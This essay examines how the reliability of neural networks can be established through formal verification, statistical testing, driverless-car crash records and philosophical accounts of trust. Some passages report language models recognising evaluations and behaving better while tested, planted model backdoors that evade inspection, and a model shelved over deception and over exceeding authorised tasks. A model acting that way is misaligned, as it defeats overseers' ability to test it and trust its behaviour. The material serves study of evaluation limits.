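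| Images | Largest change to a pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41% | 28% | 2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 42% | 28% | 4% |

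CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. Larger networks trained without regard to certificates label more than 99 per cent of its test images correctly. A network trained to be certified against a change of 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the brightness scale, mislabels more than 40 per cent of them, a loss of accuracy that would outweigh the protection in a traffic camera.

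The two networks in the first rows also show how the verifier's limits can affect a comparison. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on twice as many images for the wide network. The standard network could be robust on between 66 and 73 per cent of the images, and the wide network on between 60 and 75 per cent. The wide network may well be safer, but a developer who needs certificates would choose the standard one.

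In theory, making a network's robustness provable need not reduce its accuracy much. Albarghouthi describes a result that for any network, there exists another that approximates it as closely as desired and whose robustness can be proved with simple interval arithmetic. The result does not provide a practical way to train such a network, which may be far larger than the original.

### From one input to all inputs

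A certificate for one photograph does not cover the next one the camera takes. The beam calculation is much broader, because it covers every load up to the design load. The equivalent for a network is global robustness, which requires any two nearly identical inputs in the permitted range to get the same label.

No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of close inputs. If it distinguishes cats from dogs, there is a boundary between them, and two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. Researchers therefore make an exception for uncertain answers. An earlier definition requires that if the network classifies an input with high confidence, every close neighbour must get the same label. Athavale and colleagues propose a weaker version, in which the labels must agree only if the network classifies both inputs with high confidence. The weaker version suits a system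 that passes uncertain cases to a person, but its guarantee depends on the network's own measure of confidence.

Proving something about all pairs of inputs is harder than checking the inputs close to a single one, because the verifier has to follow two runs of the network at once. Earlier tools could do this only for networks with about 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues' tool calculates bounds on the difference between the two runs as well as on each run, and it handled networks with 500. One of their test networks sorts particle collisions at CERN, and another recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors. Both are useful, but networks that read camera images are far larger.

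### Proofs about language models

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes verification of transformers, the design behind current language models, as still at a very early stage. One reason is that attention multiplies changing values by each other, whereas a simple layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Linear bounds fit products of changing values badly. If two values can each be anything from 0 to 1, their product at the midpoint is 0.25, but the best standard linear bounds at that point are 0 and 0.5. Every layer makes the bounds looser in this way.

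Liu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by choosing between two flat bounds depending on the case. They tested the method on sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, which decide whether a review is positive or negative. A guarantee about one token covers only a small part of a conversation with a GPT-type model, because the model produces text one token at a time and each token becomes part of its next input.

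Checking every prompt individually is impossible because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out, the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A practical proof has to cover a structured set of prompts at once, such as all those that fit a pattern. The paper proposes approximating a transformer with a weighted automaton, an older and simpler kind of model for which methods of checking such sets exist. The construction covers a transformer with a single layer.

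The certificates for GPT-2's next token, described earlier, cover only changes too small to turn one word into another. Zhang and colleagues first multiplied their estimate of one source of error by a safety factor of 1.5. A search then found permitted changes that altered the next token in two certified cases, so those certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors but lowered the share of cases certified at the largest change from 54 to 40 per cent. Structural engineers have also raised safety factors after failures, but they had many more structures to learn from.

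In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a more meaningful region, which contains the synonyms of each word and everything between them. They prove how far, within this region, the features that researchers use to explain GPT-2 can depart from the values they are supposed to reproduce. Retraining one set of features with the verifier's bounds in mind reduced the proven error by about 90 per cent. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the words changed. Current verifiers cannot track the region through all of GPT-2, so they constructed it separately at each layer.

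They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21 per cent of cases. No verifier can prove that the answer stays the same in those cases, because it changes. The change may not be a fault, since "a big" and "a large" can reasonably lead to different next words. "Small changes must not change the answer" is therefore a much weaker specification for text than for photographs.

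Another approach is to change the network until it is simple enough to prove things about. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced a GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short program, then proved how the replacement behaves on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The proof does not apply to the original GPT-2, and most of the altered model remains as opaque as before.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

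In 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more ambitious use of proof. Under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", they described systems with three parts:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states exactly which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

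For a delivery drone, the world model might describe how the drone responds to its motors and to gusts up to a stated speed. The specification might require the drone to stay at least two metres from people. The verifier would have to prove that the drone meets this requirement from every permitted starting point, or that the probability of a breach stays below a stated limit.

The case for the proposal starts with bridge calculations, which are also proofs relative to a model. People rely on them although no model of wind or traffic is exact. The world model can allow a range of possibilities wide enough to include what actually happens, as partial factors do for loads. A drone's specification needs to cover only the limits that matter for flying, not everything people value. If sensors detect conditions outside the model, a simpler controller can take over and land the drone.

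The proposal also does not require anyone to understand the network. A proof can be about a plan or a piece of software that an AI system produces, which can be far easier to verify than the system itself. AI systems can help write the world model and search for the proof, which a small trusted program can then check. This part of the argument has become stronger since 2024, because AI systems now produce long computer-checked proofs in mathematics.

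Supporters can add that inspecting a network for faults, the alternative to proof, also has limits. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some flaws that no practical inspection will find. A sound proof about the model's behaviour would hold no matter who trained it.

Critics mostly accept the logic and doubt the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that people can prove things only about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that links the symbols to the world. For many of the dangers that worry people most, nobody has such a model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need an accurate mathematical model of what the sequence does in a human body, which better theorem provers would not provide.

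A cautious model is only a partial answer, because no controller can pass if the drone's world model allows gusts of any strength. If the model allows only the gusts on record, the proof does not cover stronger ones. Similarly, a calculation for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge left out the twisting that wind later caused. Engineers narrowed the gap between their models and reality over decades of building and failure. The proposal works best where people have similar experience, and it is weakest for a general assistant that may be asked to do almost anything.

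The specification raises the same difficulty as "recognise a pedestrian". A distance of two metres is exact, but the drone has to identify people before it can measure the distance to them, and it would probably use a trained network to do so. "Do not manipulate the user" is harder still to formalise. An AI system could draft a formal version, but someone would have to validate it, and if the draft ran to thousands of pages, it would be opaque too.

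In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme on the idea, with Dalrymple as its director. As of 2026, the full combination of world model, specification and proof exists mainly for small control problems. One set of problems in the 2026 competition has 12 networks for tasks described by two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. Each network marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety limits and that every marked state leads to another marked state. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state and follows the model's equations stays safe indefinitely. α,β-CROWN proved six of the networks correct and found counterexamples for the other six.

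Another set concerns the stability of a drone with four rotors. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68. To make the proofs easier, the proposers had replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations. A third set concerns networks that predict flows in a power grid, a field with well-established equations. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, but the proposers acknowledge that the changes in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

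## How much testing can show

Testing avoids two of the main obstacles to proof. It works on a network of any size, and the tester doesn't need an exact definition of a pedestrian, only people who can judge whether the network was right about each picture. But the result is statistical, because the tester observes some cases and draws a conclusion about the rest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random. The network gets one input right with probability 1 − p, and all of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, p could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have been only 5 per cent likely:

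(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, at least 95 per cent of such test series would include a failure.

A system must fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 inputs has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate has to be about 28 times lower. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total, instead of 3,000, to reach the same conclusion.

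The rule also works for continuous running, with hours in place of tests. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand units.

The requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. That figure is for one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

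### Attempts to get round the limit

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined several ways to shorten the testing. Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system's inputs arrive slowly. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to show a failure rate of one in a billion ten-hour missions. A flight-control computer, which receives about ten inputs a second, would need more than a million years.

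Another idea is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But engineers would have to show that the programs do fail independently, which requires counting joint failures that are as rare as failures of the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested less reliable programs, running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

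Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

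Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a one in a million chance of lasting a billion.

How much testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for, so these results do not set one numerical limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that readers had often credited them with such a limit. Cheap computers now allow far more simulated tests than in 1993. As the number of tests grows, the main doubts become whether the simulator is faithful and whether the software that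 checks the results is correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

### 271 million miles without a driver

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this figure from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news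 site, that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Showing that self-driving cars are slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. RAND estimated that showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises that estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using bell curves, which are inaccurate when crashes are few.

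Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, has now driven almost as far as the first of RAND's figures. Its results, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counted the crashes it reported to the federal regulator, regardless of fault, and compared them with police records for human drivers in the same areas.

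| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could account for some of this difference, but not all of it. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so if the figure for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

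The human injury rate is less certain than Waymo's. Waymo's rate is similar in every city, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.56, and the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent, which is still large.

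The record shows little about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 3 deaths over this distance, with a 20 per cent chance of one or none. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. It has also not met RAND's condition of no deaths at all. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person died.

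Waymo has also studied fatal crashes by simulating ones that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

The comparison also leaves out freeways and includes almost no driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. The comparison counts only crashes, so it omits cases such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

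### Tests drawn from the operating conditions

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws inputs from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose 2 per cent of a car's trips involve a condition missing from the tests, and the car fails on 1 in 100 of those trips. The car then fails on 1 in 5,000 trips overall, but a tester could run a million test trips without seeing this failure.

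Waymo's 271 million miles on city streets had not shown how its cars would behave at a closed freeway lane, though their failures on freeways do not contradict the record on those streets. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state barred the company's cars from freeways from 11 November. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and in one case three of them entered a closed section of Highway 101. The company said there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes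 and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Engineers have no general way to predict a system's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" a site puts on software.

### Independent tests

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds. Consecutive pictures are almost identical, so a network that labels one correctly will probably label the next correctly too, and the 3,000 pictures may be worth only a few independent tests. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) note a common belief that this dependence matters little when failures are very rare, but they call for more research.

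Copies of a system also share its faults. If three cars running the same software enter a closed road, they have probably all made the same mistake, whereas three human drivers would have made separate ones. Every other copy of the software may be about to make that mistake too. Failures can therefore come in clusters, so a count of them gives a less precise estimate of the long-run rate than the usual formulas imply.

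### A system that does not change

Zhao and colleagues point out that the standard calculations apply to a "frozen" system in an unchanging environment. Developers often release new versions of trained systems, and strictly speaking, each release resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and that testing can rule this out only if the repaired program is run for a long time.

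Waymo's figures combine every version of its software because each version alone has driven too few miles to analyse separately. The company argues that safety researchers routinely pool data on different makers' automatic brakes, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the programme has done so far, but it is less useful for judging a new release.

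A single version can still drive enough miles to test its rate of the more common harms. If one version drove 40 million miles without a serious injury, its serious-injury rate would be below 0.075 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, about a third of the human rate. The same 40 million miles would only show that its death rate was below 7.5 per 100 million miles, which is seven times the human rate.

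It is still unclear whether Waymo has fixed software that could make its cars pass school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The company finished installing a repair in November 2025. A year later, the US regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites the regulator's filing, which states that most of the incidents it had counted happened after the repair. Waymo's mileage was growing quickly, so a higher count does not prove a higher rate. The regulator has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate, and Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

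### A system that behaves the same when tested

A bridge responds to a test lorry as it would to any other lorry of the same weight, but software can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and clean their exhaust fully only while it lasted. Language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

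In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models records from tests and from real use. The models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that this made testing before release harder.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested, so its good test results depended partly on recognising the tests. Other models may recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

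Running more tests cannot correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 real task in 1,000, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in all of those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000, and it has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If it did, the rule of three would wrongly put its failure rate in use below 1 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the misbehaviour. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, but they then have to check that the new tests are as hard to recognise as they hoped.

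### Why one load test says more about a bridge

Engineers can test a new bridge with one or a few loads rather than 3,000. If the results match what structural theory predicts, they can use the theory to calculate the effects of other loads. Suppose they load the 6-metre floor beam with 10 kN per metre and its middle drops by 14 millimetres, as calculated. Within the steel's elastic range, the sag is proportional to the load, so they can expect 35 millimetres at 25 kN per metre. If the beam also holds 36 kN per metre without damage, it will hold every smaller load spread in the same way.

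Engineers can also use the theory to identify what the test left out. A stationary load doesn't show how a structure responds to wind or walking crowds, but engineers can check those effects separately once they know about them.

Littlewood and Strigini contrast software with mechanical parts, which usually fail because some stress, such as load or heat, has become too great. Engineers can therefore test a part under worse conditions than it will meet. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme in any respect. A network that recognises a pedestrian in heavy rain at night may miss one in sunshine who is carrying a large mirror. Nobody has a scale of difficulty on which passing the first test guarantees passing the second. Researchers can prove certificates that extend a test result to other inputs, but usually only to pictures that look the same as the one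 tested.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can sometimes estimate how often rare failures happen by making dangerous inputs more common in tests than in use, then correcting for the difference. Structural engineers use the same technique. If a tester makes one kind of input 1,000 times as common as in use, and it causes 5 failures in 10,000 tests, the estimated rate in use is 5 in 10 million. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used the technique on small language models to estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. It gave better estimates than extrapolating from the values inside the network, and both methods did better than random sampling. But the tester has to know which inputs to make more common.

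In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead used the probabilities that a language model calculates for its own output. From these, a developer can work out the chance that the model will give a particular harmful answer to any prompt, even if that chance is one in a billion and the answer never appears. Jones and colleagues found that the highest such chance in a set of prompts, p, rises in a regular way as the set grows. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln(p) by about the same factor.

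Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a −ln(p) of 20, which is a chance of 2 in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has a −ln(p) of 14, or 8 in 10 million. The factor is 0.7, and the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of prompts | −ln(p) for the worst | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 8 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 1 in 120 |

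A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But if the forecast is right, the worst of a million users' prompts would produce the harmful answer about once in 120 tries.

The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. In one set of experiments, on requests for dangerous information, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but too rough to show that a system narrowly meets a numerical limit. The method also requires a definition of the harmful behaviour and assumes that users' prompts resemble the tested ones.

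Zhao and colleagues propose adding evidence from outside the tests, such as proofs of robustness or records of how developers built the network. Their calculation uses what the assessor can justify believing before testing and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose a system has passed n tests. An observer with no prior opinion gives it a 50 per cent chance of passing another n. If the assessor was already 50 per cent confident that the system never fails, the chance is at least 83 per cent, and if the assessor was 90 per cent confident, it is at least 97 per cent. Most of the assurance then comes from the earlier belief. It would be hard to justify believing that a network that interprets camera images never fails, because some pictures are ambiguous even to people. Zhao and colleagues therefore aim for confidence that a network makes no *avoidable* errors.

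### Tests that stopped a release

Testing is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

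The tests could settle the question because a bad result can emerge from few trials. If a model deceives people in 1 task in 100, 300 random tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a good result more than a bad one, since a model that misbehaves even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to behave better elsewhere. The main reason to doubt a bad result is that the test may have been too artificial.

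If a model will be used heavily, good test results are weaker evidence that it will not seriously misbehave. A model that seriously misbehaves in one task in a million has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a trial. If people then gave it a billion tasks a day, it would seriously misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

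## Whether reliability can be known without understanding

People had good reason to trust Roman bridges long before anyone could calculate the stress in an arch. Some philosophers defend trust in opaque computer systems on similar grounds. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that trust in an algorithm's output can rest on evidence of its reliability, without knowledge of its inner workings. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed it for computer simulations, and Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. The argument runs as follows:

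1. A person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable process, one that tends to give true outputs.
2. People can establish that a process is reliable from evidence outside its inner workings.
3. A person can therefore be justified in believing an output without knowing how the system produced it.

The claim about justification comes from a long-standing theory of knowledge. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with two bird-watchers who both correctly name a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice guessed and the expert recognised the bird, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert could not describe how they recognised it.

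On a strict reading, an untested network's outputs are justified if it happens to be very accurate, even if nobody knows that it is reliable. This doesn't help an engineer decide whether to install it. Durán and Formanek therefore also require reasons for thinking that a system is reliable, and most of the dispute is about whether outside evidence can provide those reasons.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency only moves the problem of trust from the network to whatever explains it. Suppose a program draws a heat map of the parts of a skin photograph that led a network to diagnose cancer. A doctor who relies on the map has to trust the program, which may be just as opaque as the network. The criticism is fair for untested heat maps, but people can test explanations. Pomerleau, for example, tested his explanation of ALVINN's swerve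 on images with guardrails. Durán and Jongsma would count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

### What counts as outside evidence

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with measurements. (This is a narrower sense of "validation" than showing that a specification suits the intended use.)
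- **Robustness analysis.** They vary the model's assumptions to see whether a result persists or was a product of one simplification.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that worked in earlier systems tend to survive. Failures show what to avoid, as with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge how developers built the system and whether its results make sense.

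Durán later expanded the list and grouped it into three types of indicator: technical performance, grounding in established science, and scrutiny by other people. A 2016 face-recognition experiment shows why he thinks performance is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had presumably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this does not justify calling anyone a criminal, because the system uses nothing that researchers know about the causes of crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested that the network had mostly learned to detect smiles.

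Scrutiny played a larger part in the case of baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In 2020, researchers using software from the company BenevolentAI proposed it as a treatment for COVID-19, and other doctors objected that it might weaken patients' defences against viruses. In RECOVERY, a large British trial, 12 per cent of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those not given it. Durán counts the debate and testing as evidence for the software's reliability, but they are much better evidence for the drug. Doctors could rely on the trial whatever they thought of the software, and one good suggestion is only weak evidence that the software's next suggestion will be good.

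Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. A structural engineer can combine uncertainty about loads and steel in one calculation, but nobody has a comparable way to combine a high test score, a doubtful scientific basis and a favourable debate among experts.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already use treatments they know to be reliable without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. They have used lithium for bipolar disorder for even longer, and researchers still disagree about how it works. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing should count for more than an ability to explain.

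Plausible explanations can also mislead. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. Researchers later tested two of these drugs against a placebo and found that they were killing patients. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

The analogy with drugs is strongest for networks that have gone through something like a drug trial, with patients assigned at random and followed to see whether they did better. A score on held-out data is a much weaker test. Developers also keep releasing new versions of a network, whereas a tablet's active molecule stays the same. Even a long record of use can miss harm to a particular group. Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children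 recovering from flu or chickenpox.

### Which cases the success rate covers

A success rate is measured over a set of cases, and each case belongs to many sets. Narrowing the set to match a particular case more closely leaves fewer results from which to estimate the rate. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 970 right. It is right on 891 of the 900 scans from a new scanner and on 79 of the 100 from an old one. For a patient scanned on the old machine, 79 per cent seems more relevant than 97. But this patient is also over 80 years old, as were only ten of the old-scanner patients. The network was right about five of those ten, so the true rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

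IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had this problem. Durán describes it as accurate in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that reliability is conditional. If a face-recognition system has proved reliable on uncovered faces, people should suspend their trust in it when everyone starts wearing masks, and resume it when the masks come off or the developers adapt the system. This is sensible advice when the change is obvious, but some changes are not. In an example from Smart and colleagues, dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, and they often land in pools of oil, which polarises light more strongly. Pomerleau likewise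 had no reason to treat a bridge as a new condition until he knew that ALVINN steered by grass.

### Thermometers, simulations and experts

Scientists rely on many things they do not fully understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that they can be justified in relying on networks too, but argues that the reasons that usually justify such reliance do not apply to networks.

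People used thermometers, lenses and litmus successfully before they could explain them. Duede attributes this to a physical process that tied each reading to the thing measured, and to experiments that had established when the tie held. A simulation has no such tie, but somebody knows the principles behind its equations and the conditions under which they apply. Nobody knows what principles a trained network's function embodies. A network also differs from a human expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because other mathematicians can check the proof.

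Duede also denies that a good test record alone can establish reliability. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Unusual cases may also be more common in the world than in the test.

The contrast with thermometers may be too sharp, since a camera and a network also form a physical chain from the road to the steering wheel. The thermometer's additional advantage is its regularity. Mercury that expands steadily from 0 to 50 degrees and from 60 to 100 will not suddenly shrink at 55, and people could rely on this before they had a theory of heat. An image network may change its answer when every pixel changes by one brightness step, so good results on two pictures are weak evidence that it will do well on a third that lies between them.

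### Errors that look like results

Creel argues that transparency is needed partly to catch artefacts, errors that look like genuine findings. Outside evidence is sometimes enough to reveal one, as when the cosmology packages CLASS and CAMB disagreed, though cosmologists needed readable code to locate the errors. Such a comparison requires a second system that does not share the mistake.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a harder case. A 1990s project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same data, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had been sending them straight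 to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Sending such patients home as "low risk" could have killed them.

A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in it had received the same extra care. Doctors noticed it because they could read the rule. The developers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had spotted, so they decided not to use it on patients. Durán cites the case to show that accuracy and scientific grounding are not enough without scrutiny by practitioners. That is right, but the practitioners also needed a rule they could read. A randomised trial of the network might also have revealed the danger, but only after some patients had died.

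Humphreys raised a related objection, that one serious mistake can destroy trust in a system that performs very well on average. For example, people may stop trusting a forensic program that identifies the wrong person as a suspect, even if its success rate is high. Durán's first reply is to run the program again under similar conditions, since a mistake that does not recur may have been bad luck. This test is nearly useless for most networks, because a second run repeats the same arithmetic and would reveal little except a hardware glitch. Durán also advises people to replace an indicator when a better one contradicts it, and to let experts overrule the system, which helps after someone has recognised the mistake.

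### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It is probably the best example of justified reliance on an opaque system. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which biologists can check against measured structures.

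The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that opaque networks create a new problem for science because nobody understands them. Researchers routinely depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check, but they trust that somebody understands it. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Biologists need convincing empirical evidence that the network is reliable in the context at hand, and trustworthy researchers who gathered that evidence properly. They do not need to trust the network or anyone's understanding of it. CASP supplies both the evidence and the researchers for the kinds of protein in the contest. This dependence is not new, since biologists relied on other people's measurements long before AlphaFold2.

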